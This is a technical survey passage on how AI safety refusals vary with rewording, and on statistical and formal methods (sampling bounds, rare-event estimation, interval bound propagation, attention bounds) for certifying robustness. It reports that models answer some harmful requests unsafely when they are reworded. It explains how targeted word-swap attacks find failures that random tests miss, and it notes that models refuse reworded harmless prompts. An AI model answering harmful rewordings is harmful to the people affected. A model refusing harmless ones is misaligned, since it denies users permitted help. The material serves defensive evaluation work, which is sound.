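Larger changes of wording have larger effects on individual requests, even when the average rate of unsafe answers changes little. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 370 harmful requests on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, none of which is among today's strongest models. Each request appeared in five versions: the original, a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question.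 Averaged over the models, the share of unsafe answers was between 8% and 13% for every version. Yet 5% to 13% of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other.

The clearest case is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of the original requests and to a slightly or much smaller share of each reworded set. But it failed on different requests in different wordings, and 27.8% of requests got an unsafe answer in at least one wording. Leaving out rewordings that had drifted from the original request only reduced this figure to 25.9%.

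*Prompt Injection Evaluations* reports a similar gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The study took about 65 requests that each model refused and wrote 25 variants of each request, changing the framing or scope rather than swapping synonyms. The models refused about 95% of the variants, but GPT-4.1 failed to refuse at least one variant for 32% of its requests, and GPT-4o for 28%. If GPT-4o's failures had been spread evenly and independently, about 67% of its requests would have had at least one. The failures were therefore concentrated in a minority of requests, which an average refusal rate does not identify.

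This inconsistency also occurs with harmless requests. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, collected about 10,000 harmless prompts in groups of near-equivalents and found that models accept one wording and refuse another. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, models refused at least one rewording of 6% to 18% of the harmless prompts they had answered.

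A model's verdict can change even when the wording doesn't. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. The verdict changed at least once for 32% of the prompts. Researchers who try each wording only once could mistake this randomness for an effect of wording. Zhou and colleagues checked for it by setting the temperature to zero and running the original requests five times on two of their models. None of the 370 requests switched from safe to unsafe, so randomness can't explain their results for those two models.

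### What a random sample proves

Yang and colleagues replace the yes-or-no property with a number, the share of rewordings that a model gets right. For a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and with refusal as the right response, this is

$$PR = \frac{|\{x' \in B(x) : \text{the model refuses } x'\}|}{|B(x)|}.$$

A certificate proves that $PR = 1$. Computing $PR$ exactly is the #P-hard counting task, but a random sample is enough to estimate it. A program draws a prompt from $B(x)$ by picking an option uniformly and independently at each position. It draws $N$ prompts this way and runs the model on each. The estimate $\widehat{PR}$ is the share of these prompts that the model refuses.

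Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, limits the chance that the estimate is wrong by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$P\left(|\widehat{PR} - PR| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

To keep this chance below $\delta$, set the right-hand side to less than $\delta$ and solve for $N$:

$$N > \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the numerator is $\ln 200 \approx 5.30$ and the denominator is 0.0002, so about 26,500 samples are enough. With that many, a tester gets an estimate within one percentage point of the true value at least 99% of the time. At 1,000 prompts per second, the test takes less than half a minute. Raising the confidence to 99.9% ($\delta = 0.001$) increases the number of samples only to about 38,000, but narrowing the margin of error to 0.1 percentage points ($\varepsilon = 0.001$) increases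 it to about 2.6 million.

The size of $B(x)$ doesn't appear in the formula, so the same 26,500 samples work for a paragraph and for a film review with $10^{31}$ rewordings. This makes sampling practical even when there are too many prompts to check them all. But the guarantee concerns only the share of prompts that fail, and if 1% of $10^{31}$ prompts fail, there are still $10^{29}$ failures.

If no prompt in the sample fails, the tester can make a stronger claim than Hoeffding's inequality gives. If a share $p$ of all the prompts fail, the chance that $N$ random draws miss them all is $(1-p)^N$. With 26,500 draws, this is below 1% whenever $p$ exceeds about 0.017%, so the tester can rule out larger shares with 99% confidence. With $10^{31}$ prompts, more than $10^{27}$ could still fail. The Clopper–Pearson interval also handles samples with some failures, and according to *Lumos* (2025),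 earlier statistical certifiers for language-model systems used it.

The estimate also depends on how the tester draws the sample. For the 100-word text with five options for each word, one of them the original, a uniform draw changes about 80 words on average. About one draw in $10^{59}$ would change five words or fewer, and those rewordings look most like the original. A tester who cares about such light edits has to sample them separately, for instance by capping the number of changes.

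### Why BERT resists random swaps but not chosen ones

Yang and colleagues compared random and deliberate word substitutions on BERT, a 2018 model, using film reviews averaging 215 words. Each word had up to five synonyms. When only a few words were changed, they tried every combination. When more were changed, up to a quarter of the words in a review, they ran an attack and separately tested a random sample of 5,000 rewordings per review.

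| Rewordings | Result for BERT |
|---|---|
| Every change of one word | 87.3% of reviews kept the right label throughout |
| Every change of up to two words | 74.1% kept it throughout |
| Every change of up to three words | 61.5% kept it throughout |
| Attack, up to 25% of words | 10.1% survived |
| 5,000 random rewordings, up to 25% of words | 90.7% of reviews kept the right label in more than nine out of ten |

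The attack succeeded on 89.9% of the reviews and changed 4.5 words on average. If the reviews in the last two rows were similar, the attack succeeded on at least four in five of them even though most random rewordings of those same reviews failed.

These results are compatible because an attack needs only one failing combination, while the random test measures how common such combinations are. Suppose a review fails only when four particular words change to four particular synonyms. If a random rewording changes a quarter of the words and picks one of five synonyms for each, a given swap occurs with probability 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/20. All four occur together with probability $1/20^4$, or one in 160,000. A sample of 5,000 rewordings would probably miss the failure, and $PR$ would be 99.999%.

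An attacker can search for the four swaps one at a time instead of waiting for them to occur together. Yang and colleagues' attack does this. At each step it looks for the position where a replacement would most reduce the classifier's confidence in the right label, tries the synonyms there and keeps the most promising texts. Trying five synonyms at each of 215 positions takes 1,075 runs of the model, so a simple attack could make four such swaps in about 4,300 runs. This works only if each swap brings the text measurably closer to failure. If the first three had no visible effect, the attack would be little better than random search.

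Yang and colleagues suggest that many of the failures they found are ordinary mistakes of the kind the classifier also makes on new texts. Choosing synonyms at random would occasionally turn one up. Almost every review has a failing rewording within a few swaps, but such rewordings make up only a small part of the perturbation set, so a model can do well on ordinary text despite them.

### Estimating failures that are too rare to observe

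Testing a random sample of $N$ rewordings gives little information about failures much rarer than one in $N$. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the estimate is then almost always zero, whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. Several methods try to learn about these rarer failures by adding an assumption about the model or by searching for the failures directly.

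*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) describes RoMA, a method that makes up to 1,000 rewordings of a sentence by replacing randomly chosen words with words that have similar vectors. For each rewording, it records a classifier's confidence in the runner-up label. If these scores follow a normal distribution, their mean and standard deviation determine how often the classifier would choose the runner-up instead.

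Suppose the scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.075, and the runner-up wins when the score exceeds 0.5. That threshold is four standard deviations above the mean, so under a normal distribution the probability of exceeding it is about one in 31,600. The method can produce this estimate even if none of its 1,000 rewordings causes a failure, and it needs only the classifier's scores, not its weights.

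The accuracy of RoMA's estimate depends on how well the scores fit a bell curve. RoMA tests the fit and, if the scores fail, applies a mathematical transformation (Box–Cox) that can make them fit. Levy and colleagues applied RoMA to two versions of BERT that classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They estimated that the versions keep the right label in 97.2% and 96.6% of rewordings. The scores passed the test for 82% of sentences in one version and 75% in the other, so the bell-curve assumption failed for the rest.

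The team checked RoMA's estimates against exact counts on six small networks that don't process text. The two never differed by more than about one percentage point. But those networks failed on 11% to 95% of their inputs, and plain sampling would have measured such rates just as well. The comparison doesn't test the method where it would be most useful, on failures too rare to appear in the sample. A set of 1,000 scores can fit a bell curve closely in the middle and still have far more extreme values than the curve predicts.

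The team also tried typos that replace a single character. These scores didn't fit a bell curve even after the transformation, but there were few enough typos to check them all. The estimates from a sample of sentences, 94.4% and 93.9%, were close to the exact values of 94.6% and 93.8%. This suggests that sampling can estimate averages well, but it again gives little evidence about rare failures.

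Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a small transformer would predict a particular next token on random inputs. They built these inputs by choosing each token independently, as a random synonym swap does. They used more than four billion runs to find the true probabilities, which lay between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and then gave each method only 65,536 runs to estimate them.

The more accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws dangerous inputs more often than they normally occur and corrects for this afterwards. In the film-review example, the failure needs four swaps that each have probability 1/20. If the sampler raises each of these probabilities to 1/2, the failure appears in one draw out of 16. The sampler gives each appearance a weight of $(1/10)^4$, because each swap was ten times too likely. The average is $1/16 \times 1/10{,}000$, or one in 160,000,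 which is the true probability.

Wu and Hilton use the model's gradients (the rates at which its output changes with its input) to find which swaps the sampler should favour. They note that this task is at least as hard as searching for a failure directly. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that for the rarest events the search often finds nothing and the estimate falls to zero. As with a failed attack, a tester can't tell from the zero whether the model is safe or the search was poor.

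Other methods avoid the search by working with the vector from which the model computes its final prediction. Wu and Hilton split each of these vectors into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, so that $n$ real vectors yielded $n^2$ artificial ones. This assumes that the parts vary independently, and Parulekar and Liu found that it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. Their method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so it can estimate a probability of one in a million as six successive steps of one in ten. It was often more accurate, but it also assumes a distribution for the vectors.

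Both studies used transformers with at most four layers and considered a single output token rather than a refusal. Even if the methods worked on a full-sized chatbot, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ would leave $10^{22}$ failing prompts among $10^{31}$.

### Accidents and adversaries

How much these remaining failures matter depends on who chooses the words. Most people who reword a request aren't looking for a weakness, so their choices are more like random draws than an attack. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) treats resistance to random changes that preserve meaning as a goal in itself. It finds that such changes shift a model's internal outputs in a consistent direction, and that correcting the shift recovers much of the lost performance without retraining.

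Levy and colleagues cite aviation guidelines that require numerical measures of reliability, and the share of inputs that fail is one such measure. A developer who had ruled out a failure rate above 0.017% could expect at most about 170 failures if a million people each sent one random rewording. The sample can cover several requests as well as several wordings. Wadhwa and colleagues combine such a sample with bounds on the model's possible answers to each prompt.

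This reasoning holds only if the test prompts resemble the ones people will send and the calculation accounts for the scale of use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address scale in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, fit a curve to the ten riskiest prompts and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of their misuse tests. The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source and that users don't adapt to the model's answers.

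An attacker adapts, but even one who only tries random rewordings will eventually find a failure. If the model fails to refuse 1% of the rewordings, an attacker has a 63% chance of finding a failure in 100 independent attempts and a more than 99% chance in 500. An attacker who can see confidence scores, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment, may need far fewer attempts. Once someone finds a prompt that works, other people can copy it.

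In mathematical terms, a failure rate belongs to a model together with a distribution $D$ over prompts:

$$P_D(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x' \in B(x)} D(x') \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the model answers } x'],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the model answers the prompt and 0 if it refuses. A tester who samples uniformly estimates this sum for one choice of $D$. An attacker can choose a different $D$ that puts all its weight on one failing prompt, and the failure rate becomes 100%, however small the tester's estimate was. The sum is zero for every possible $D$ only if the model refuses every prompt in $B(x)$.

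## How can one region of embedding space cover every combination?

A network does its arithmetic on embeddings, so a verifier can reason about regions of embedding space instead of separate prompts. It encloses the embeddings of each synonym set in a simple region, then works out the lowest and highest outputs the network could give if each embedding lay anywhere in its region. Every prompt in $B(x)$ takes one embedding from each region, so these limits hold for all the prompts at once. The work grows with the total number of synonym options rather than the number of combinations.

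In 2019, Huang et al. and Jia et al. applied this idea to text using interval bound propagation (IBP), a method developed for image classifiers.

### A box for each word

The simplest region is a box, which has a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate of the embedding. If $\phi(w)_j$ is coordinate $j$ of the embedding of word $w$, the limits at position $i$ are

$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j.$$

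Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates, with "enter" at (1, 3), "access" at (2, 2) and "infiltrate" at (3, 1). Both coordinates range from 1 to 3, so the box is the square with opposite corners at (1, 1) and (3, 3). Most points in the square are not the embeddings of words. A word without substitutes has a box of zero width.

For the locked-house request, five such boxes cover all 288 prompts. Jia and colleagues used embeddings of 300 numbers. At that size, a program would read 150,000 numbers to build the boxes for the 100-word text with five options per word.

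### Carrying the boxes through the network

IBP replaces every number in the network's calculation with an interval $[\ell, u]$ that is certain to contain it. Each kind of operation needs a rule that turns the intervals of its inputs into an interval for its result.

| Operation | Interval for the result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, $a \cdot z + b$ with fixed weights $a$ | $\mu \pm r$, where $\mu = a \cdot \frac{\ell + u}{2} + b$ and $r = \lvert a \rvert \cdot \frac{u - \ell}{2}$ | $z_1 + z_2$, both in [1, 3], gives [2, 6] |
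| Increasing function, such as ReLU | apply the function to both ends | [−2, 5] becomes [0, 5] |
| Product of two intervals | smallest and largest of the four products of their ends | [−1, 2] × [3, 4] gives [−4, 8] |
| Softmax, weight of item $c$ | highest value: $\frac{e^{u_c}}{e^{u_c} + \sum_{j \ne c} e^{\ell_j}}$; swap the limits for the lowest | two scores in [0, 1] give weights in [0.27, 0.73] |

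The first two rules were enough for the image networks in earlier work. Jia and colleagues added the other two because many text models multiply one computed number by another or use softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

The starting boxes contain all the real inputs, and each rule gives an interval that contains every value those inputs could produce, so the interval for the final score contains the scores of all the prompts in $B(x)$. Suppose a detector labels a prompt harmful when its score is at least 0. A final interval of [0.3, 2.1] proves that the detector labels all 288 prompts harmful. An interval of [−0.4, 2.8] neither proves nor disproves this, because the negative scores may come from points in the boxes that match no prompt. If there are several possible labels, the verifier checks that the lower limit for the right label's score exceeds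 the upper limits for all the others.

According to Huang and colleagues, calculating the lower and upper limits takes as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, one for each. The amount of computation doesn't depend on how many words may change.

### Why a true property can go unproved

Take a tiny detector that multiplies the two coordinates from the example above and labels the word harmful if the product is at least 2. The products for "enter", "access" and "infiltrate" are 3, 4 and 3, so the detector labels all three harmful. If $a$ is the first coordinate, the second is $4 - a$, and the detector computes

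$$a(4 - a),$$

which stays between 3 and 4 for every $a$ from 1 to 3. But IBP starts from the interval [1, 3] for each factor, and the product rule gives [1, 9]. The lower limit is below 2, so the verifier can't certify a property that is true.

The value 1 comes from the corner (1, 1) of the box, where both coordinates are at their lowest. No option is near that corner, because a word with a lower first coordinate always has a higher second one. The box represents the range of each coordinate but not the relationship between them. The product rule is correct, since two factors that vary independently between 1 and 3 can have any product from 1 to 9.

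The bounds also depend on how the network carries out the calculation. The same function can be written as $4 - (a-2)^2$. If $a$ is in [1, 3], then $a - 2$ is in [−1, 1], its square is in [0, 1], and the result is in [3, 4], which is the exact range. Two networks can therefore give identical answers to every prompt while IBP certifies only one of them.

Softmax causes a similar loss. In the table's example, IBP allows both weights to be 0.73 at once, although real weights add up to 1. Attention layers combine softmax with products, so deep transformers are especially difficult for IBP.

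The losses can also grow from one step to the next. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example in which each step rotates a pair of numbers by an eighth of a turn and shrinks it to 85% of its length. If each number starts with an uncertainty of ±1, the true uncertainty after ten steps is ±0.19. IBP fits a new upright box around the rotated one at every step, which makes the box 1.2 times as wide each time, so after ten steps it gives ±6.2. Mathematicians call this apparent growth the wrapping effect.

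Xie and Alanwar observed this effect in two trained networks that rotate their internal state as they read. For changes of at most $10^{-8}$ to each coordinate, IBP with boxes overstated the possible damage by a factor of about $5 \times 10^{65}$ relative to the networks' true sensitivity. Discs, which keep their shape when they turn, overstated it by a factor of 5,000 to 6,000 on the same networks. Most of the failure therefore came from using boxes.

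### Hulls and simplices

The convex hull is a tighter region than the box. It is the smallest region that contains the points and the straight line segment between any two points in the region. In the example, the hull is the line segment from (1, 3) to (3, 1). The product is at least 3 everywhere on that segment, so a verifier that could find the lowest value on the hull would certify the tiny detector.

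Casadio and colleagues call convex hulls ideal for precision, but give the computational complexity of constructing one as $O(p^{m/2})$ for $p$ points in $m$ dimensions. They compare this with $O(m \cdot p)$ for a zonotope, a shape made by adding line segments. Boxes are the simplest zonotopes, with every segment parallel to an axis.

For a linear layer, a verifier can try every word instead of constructing the hull, because a linear function reaches its lowest and highest values on a hull at the original points. The sum of the two coordinates is 4 for each of the three words, so trying them gives exactly [4, 4], while the box gives [2, 6]. If the layer combines several words, their contributions add up, so the verifier can find the extremes for each word separately. This stops working after the first nonlinear step, which can bend the hull into a shape that is no longer the hull of a few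 known points. IBP then goes back to boxes.

When the number of changes is limited, a set of boxes is larger than necessary, because it also contains the prompts in which every word has changed. Huang and colleagues use hulls to certify networks in this setting. For a cap of one change, they join a prompt's embeddings into one long vector and take the hull of the original prompt $v_0$ and the $M$ prompts $v_1, \dots, v_M$ that differ from it by one substitution. They call this hull a simplex. For the locked-house request, it has 12 corners, one for the original and one for each of the 11 single swaps.

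For a cap of $\delta$ changes, they keep the same number of corners but move each one $\delta$ times as far from the original:

$$v_0 + \delta\,(v_m - v_0), \qquad m = 1, \dots, M.$$

The case $\delta = 2$ illustrates why this covers every permitted prompt. Two swaps $a$ and $b$ at different positions change different parts of the long vector, so making both gives $v_0 + (v_a - v_0) + (v_b - v_0)$. This point is halfway between the stretched corners for $a$ and $b$, so the hull contains it. The same 12 corners cover all 59 locked-house prompts with at most two changes.

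The disadvantage is that the stretched corners lie beyond any real synonym. Suppose two words each have one coordinate, which a swap raises from 0 to 1. With a cap of one change, the simplex correctly limits the sum of the coordinates to 1, while the boxes allow 2. With a cap of two, the simplex includes the point (2, 0), which lies outside the boxes. Simplices are therefore most useful for small caps.

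### Checking the method against the exact answer

Huang and colleagues tested their method on single sentences from film reviews, which are short enough to check every variant. With up to three changes, no sentence had more than 5,136 synonym variants or about 1.4 million typo variants. The researchers could therefore calculate robust accuracy exactly and compare it with accuracy under HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose substitutions. All the models were small convolutional networks, which slide a filter over a few neighbouring words or characters at a time.

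| Training | Typos: right under attack | Typos: right on every variant | Synonyms: right under attack | Synonyms: right on every variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.5% | 10.3% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| Attack examples added | 74.9% | 25.8% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| Trained for certification | 73.1% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

The attack makes the last two networks look about equally robust to typos, but the complete check shows that one is almost three times as robust as the other. The attack also missed some simple failures. Only the complete check found that changing "provides" to "gives" at the end of one sentence reversed a network's prediction.

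The advantage of certified training over adding attack examples was much smaller for synonyms, at about two percentage points. There were far fewer synonym variants, so an attack could cover more of them. Certified training also lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences from 79.8% to 74.2% for the typo network and from 84.8% to 81.7% for the synonym network.

### Training against the bound

Because IBP proves little about networks trained in the usual way, both teams changed the training to suit the verifier. Training normally lowers a "loss", a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. Jia and colleagues instead minimize a mixture

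$$(1 - \kappa)\, f(x) + \kappa\, \bar{f}(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the loss on the original text and $\bar{f}(x)$ is IBP's upper limit on the loss over all of $B(x)$. The setting $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, determines how much the worst case counts. The interval rules are made of ordinary arithmetic, so the standard training algorithm can calculate how each weight affects the limit. A low enough limit proves that the network is right on every rewording, whereas adding reworded examples to the training data covers only the examples added.

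This is hard to learn if the boxes are full-sized from the start, so Jia and colleagues begin with each box shrunk to the original word and gradually expand it to full size. When they used full-sized boxes throughout, certified accuracy on a set of trial reviews fell from 72.5% to 67.6% for one network and from 62.5% to 43.7% for another. Certified training took two to four times as long per pass through the data as normal training.

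They tested five networks on two tasks: labelling film reviews positive or negative, and deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They allowed substitutions only in the second sentence of each pair. The simplest networks average or add up the word vectors. The others are a convolutional network, an LSTM (which reads the text word by word and keeps a running memory) and an early attention model.

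| Network | Normal: under attack | Normal: certified | Trained for certification: under attack | Trained for certification: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, averaged vectors | 9.6% | 0.8% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| Reviews, convolutional | 7.9% | 0.1% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Reviews, LSTM | 6.9% | 0.0% | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| Sentence pairs, summed vectors | 40.5% | 2.3% | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| Sentence pairs, attention | 40.3% | 1.4% | 73.7% | 72.4% |

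After certified training, the upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy differ by at most 2.3 points. The LSTM had the lowest certified accuracy, and Jia and colleagues suggest that its bounds loosen over its long chain of steps. Long chains don't always prevent a proof, though. They also trained an LSTM to tell whether the first and last words of a short sequence matched, and certified every test sequence against replacing all the words in between with any words at all.

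Training for certification lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. The resulting network was right on only 86% of its training reviews, less than the normal network achieved on new ones, and making it larger didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimization or tighter bounds might recover some of the loss. When attacks succeeded, the normal network had been more than 70% confident in its original answer in 92% of cases, compared with 14% for the network trained for certification.

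Xie and Alanwar found the same dependence on training in newer designs. They trained small two-layer networks, including Mamba, on film reviews. Mamba is a state-space model that reads text token by token and keeps a memory of fixed size. With normal training, IBP certified none of the reviews against synonym substitution, while attacks put an upper limit of about 50% on robust accuracy. IBP overstated these networks' sensitivity to small changes by a factor of 508 to 178,000. Certified training reduced this factor to between 1.65 and 2.01.

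Their best-performing network, a simplified relative of the LSTM, classified 83.7% of unaltered reviews correctly. They certified it on 72.2% of reviews, however many copies of a neutral passage came before the review. But after 4,096 further words, the network kept no detectable trace of the review. Training had made long texts easier to certify partly by limiting how long any word could affect the result.

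A more elaborate relaxation may not help once a network has been trained to work well with boxes. Xie and Alanwar also tried CROWN-IBP, which combines intervals with straight-line bounds, on several networks they had trained with IBP. Plain intervals certified 38.5% to 59% of the reviews, while CROWN-IBP certified only 9% to 48% because its intermediate boxes were looser.

### Arranging words to fit their boxes

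The size of the boxes depends on where the embeddings lie, and training can move them. Jia and colleagues started with fixed 300-number vectors and passed each through a small layer that the network learned along with everything else:

$$\phi(w) = \text{ReLU}\big(g(\phi_{\text{fixed}}(w))\big),$$

where $g$ is linear. The verifier draws the boxes after this layer. It can do so because the layer handles each word separately, so running every option through it is cheap.

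This is the same advantage as in the example where the two coordinates add up to 4. If a layer computes the sum before the box is drawn, all three words land on one point and no uncertainty carries forward. Without the layer, or with the boxes drawn before it, Jia and colleagues couldn't train a convolutional network to more than 52.2% certified accuracy on their trial reviews. Measured relative to the spread of the whole vocabulary, the layer narrowed the boxes for 78.2% of the words with substitutes in the network trained for certification, and for 54.5% in the normally trained network.

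Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replaced ordinary embeddings with counter-fitted ones, in which synonyms are closer together. For a normally trained network and one substitution, IBP could then verify up to 33.2% more examples.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, made the arrangement of words a training goal of its own. They prove that, for a fixed network of linear layers and increasing functions, the width of the output intervals is at most a constant times the width of the widest input boxes. Narrower boxes therefore reduce this limit on the looseness at the output. But pulling synonyms together can also bring unrelated words together, since chains of synonyms connect them. The loss for a word $w$ has a part for each concern:

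$$\Big\| \max_{w' \in S(w)} \big|\phi(w) - \phi(w')\big| \Big\|_1 + \alpha - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \min\big(\|\phi(w) - \phi(\tilde{w}_m)\|_1,\ \alpha\big).$$

The first term sums, over all coordinates, the largest distance from $w$ to any synonym in that coordinate. The rest is a penalty when $M$ randomly chosen words $\tilde{w}_m$ are closer to $w$ than a set distance $\alpha$. Moving them farther away than $\alpha$ does not reduce the loss further. Wang and colleagues call this a triplet loss because it involves a word, its synonyms and its non-synonyms.

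They tested it with a convolutional network on three review datasets, using the synonym sets of Jia and colleagues. SST-2 contains single sentences, IMDB contains whole film reviews, and Yelp contains whole business reviews. The figures are certified accuracy.

| Training | IMDB | Yelp | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 76.73% | 88.72% | 69.15% |
| Triplet loss, then normal training | 72.37% | 89.51% | 66.86% |
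| Triplet loss and IBP | 84.78% | 93.66% | 76.95% |

Even without IBP in training, the new embeddings made most reviews certifiable. This worked only because normal training lasted a single pass through the data, and certified accuracy fell when it continued. When Wang and colleagues measured distance using only the coordinate with the largest difference, certified accuracy on IMDB was 60.60% instead of 84.78%, because a box can be wide in all its other coordinates too.

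A few points of the IMDB result come from words that the attacker can't change. Jia and colleagues had deleted all words outside the vocabulary of their synonym list. Such words have no substitutes, and a network could achieve high certified accuracy by relying on them. Wang and colleagues kept these words because deleting them would have left some short Yelp reviews empty. With the words deleted, their method certified 82.40% on IMDB, still about six points more than IBP alone.

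They also trained networks on only some of each word's synonyms and then certified the networks against the full sets. IBP alone lost accuracy quickly as the share of synonyms used in training fell, while the triplet loss with normal training was fairly stable. This stability is useful when a developer's synonym list is incomplete, but the certificate still covers only the words on the list used for the proof. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their combination with IBP doesn't extend to BERT, because bounds on attention layers are too loose.

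### Limiting the network's sensitivity

Instead of following a box through the network, a verifier can use a limit on how fast the output changes. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, define a growth bound matrix $\mathcal{M}$ whose entry $\mathcal{M}_{ij}$ is at least as large as the rate at which input $j$ can change output $i$, anywhere in the permitted region. If a substitution changes input $j$ by $\delta_j$, then

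$$|F_i(x') - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j \mathcal{M}_{ij}\, |\delta_j|.$$

In the earlier example, the function $a(4-a)$ changes at a rate of at most 2 when $a$ is between 1 and 3. The original value $a = 2$ gives a score of 4. The substitutes are at most 1 away, so the score can't fall below $4 - 2 \times 1 = 2$, which just meets the threshold that IBP failed to prove.

Bouri and Saoud add the sum of the matrix entries to the training loss, which makes the network less sensitive overall. Their convolutional network classified 90.2% of unaltered film reviews correctly, compared with 81.7% for one trained with IBP. Their method also trains faster. For an LSTM that reads in both directions, a pass through the data took 25 seconds instead of almost five minutes.

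Under three attacks, the convolutional network classified 76.3%, 76.6% and 84.3% of reviews correctly, and the IBP-trained one about 76% each time. The 84.3% is the accuracy under the weakest attack, though the paper's introduction calls it "certified robust accuracy". These figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. The paper gives no lower bound, because it doesn't report for how many reviews the inequality proves the label. For the LSTM, the matrix describes only the last step in each direction. A proof for a whole text would also have to account for how a change to an early word affects every step after it.

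A successor method also limits how fast the rates themselves change. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a second term to the inequality:

$$|F_i(x') - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j \mathcal{M}_{ij}\, |\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j,k} \mathcal{T}_{ijk}\, |\delta_j|\, |\delta_k|,$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ limits the second derivatives. They present this as a stronger guarantee, but for a given network it is never tighter than the first inequality, because it adds a positive amount to a limit that already holds. For $a(4-a)$ the second derivative is −2, so the lower limit on the score drops from 2 to 1. A second-order bound is useful if its first term contains the actual rate of change at the original word. That rate is 0 at $a = 2$, which would give $4 - 0 - 1 = 3$, the exact minimum.

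Training with the extra term may still make a network more robust, but the reported improvement is hard to interpret. On a set of questions that the network sorts into ten topics, the paper gives a "certified" accuracy of 90.7%, up from 67.3% for the 2025 method. This too is accuracy under attack, and it counts only questions that the network sorted correctly before the attack. The network sorted only 63.3% of all unaltered questions correctly, so it would withstand the attack on about 57% of the whole set. The 67.3% comes directly from the 2025 paper, which describes its test questions only as a random sample. If that sample included questions the network got wrong, the newer method did worse than the older one on this test.

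## How far do these bounds reach in transformers?

Chatbots and most modern safety detectors are transformers. Intervals can certify small networks trained for the purpose, but in a deep transformer they soon become too wide to prove anything. The main obstacle is attention, the operation that combines information from different words. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), Shi, Zhang and colleagues built the first verifier for networks with attention layers, and later researchers have tightened its bounds. Most of the resulting certificates cover only small models, short sentences and changes to one or two words.

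### Why attention is hard to bound

An attention layer multiplies the vector at each position $i$ by three fixed matrices, which gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It scores each pair of positions, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and outputs a weighted average of the values:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j,$$

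where $d$ is the number of coordinates in a query.

Attention can multiply two uncertain numbers together, whereas a simple feed-forward network only multiplies by fixed weights. Suppose only "enter" may change in the locked-house request. In the first attention layer, the query, key and value at that position are uncertain, and all the others are known exactly. But the layer mixes the uncertain value into the output at every position. From the second layer on, all the queries, keys and values are uncertain, and each attention score is a sum of dozens of products of two uncertain numbers.

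The exponentials magnify the uncertainty. If a score can vary by 1 in either direction, its exponential can vary by a factor of about 7. If the score can vary by 5, the factor is about 22,000. The layer then divides by a sum of such exponentials and multiplies the result by uncertain values. Interval bound propagation loses precision at each of these steps, and the next layer starts from the widened intervals.

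### Bounding a product with planes

Shi and colleagues use linear relaxation, which tracks how each number in the calculation depends on the input. For each number, the verifier stores a lower and an upper bound, both linear functions of the uncertain embeddings. Linear layers turn these functions into new linear functions, so only the nonlinear steps lose precision.

For a product $qk$, the verifier needs a plane above the curved surface and another below it. Let $q$ lie between $q_L$ and $q_U$, and $k$ between $k_L$ and $k_U$. Then $q - q_L$ and $k_U - k$ are both at least 0, and so is their product. Multiplying out and rearranging gives

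$$qk \le k_U\, q + q_L\, k - q_L k_U.$$

This is the upper plane that Shi and colleagues use. The inequality $(q_U - q)(k - k_L) \ge 0$ gives a second upper plane, $qk \le k_L\, q + q_U\, k - q_U k_L$. If $q$ and $k$ are both in [1, 3], the two planes are $3q + k - 3$ and $q + 3k - 3$.

| $(q, k)$ | True product | First plane | Second plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 5 | 5 |
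| (3, 1) | 3 | 7 | 3 |

Each plane is exact at one of the outer points and much too high at the other. The lower plane comes from $(q - 1)(k - 1) \ge 0$, which gives $qk \ge q + k - 1$.

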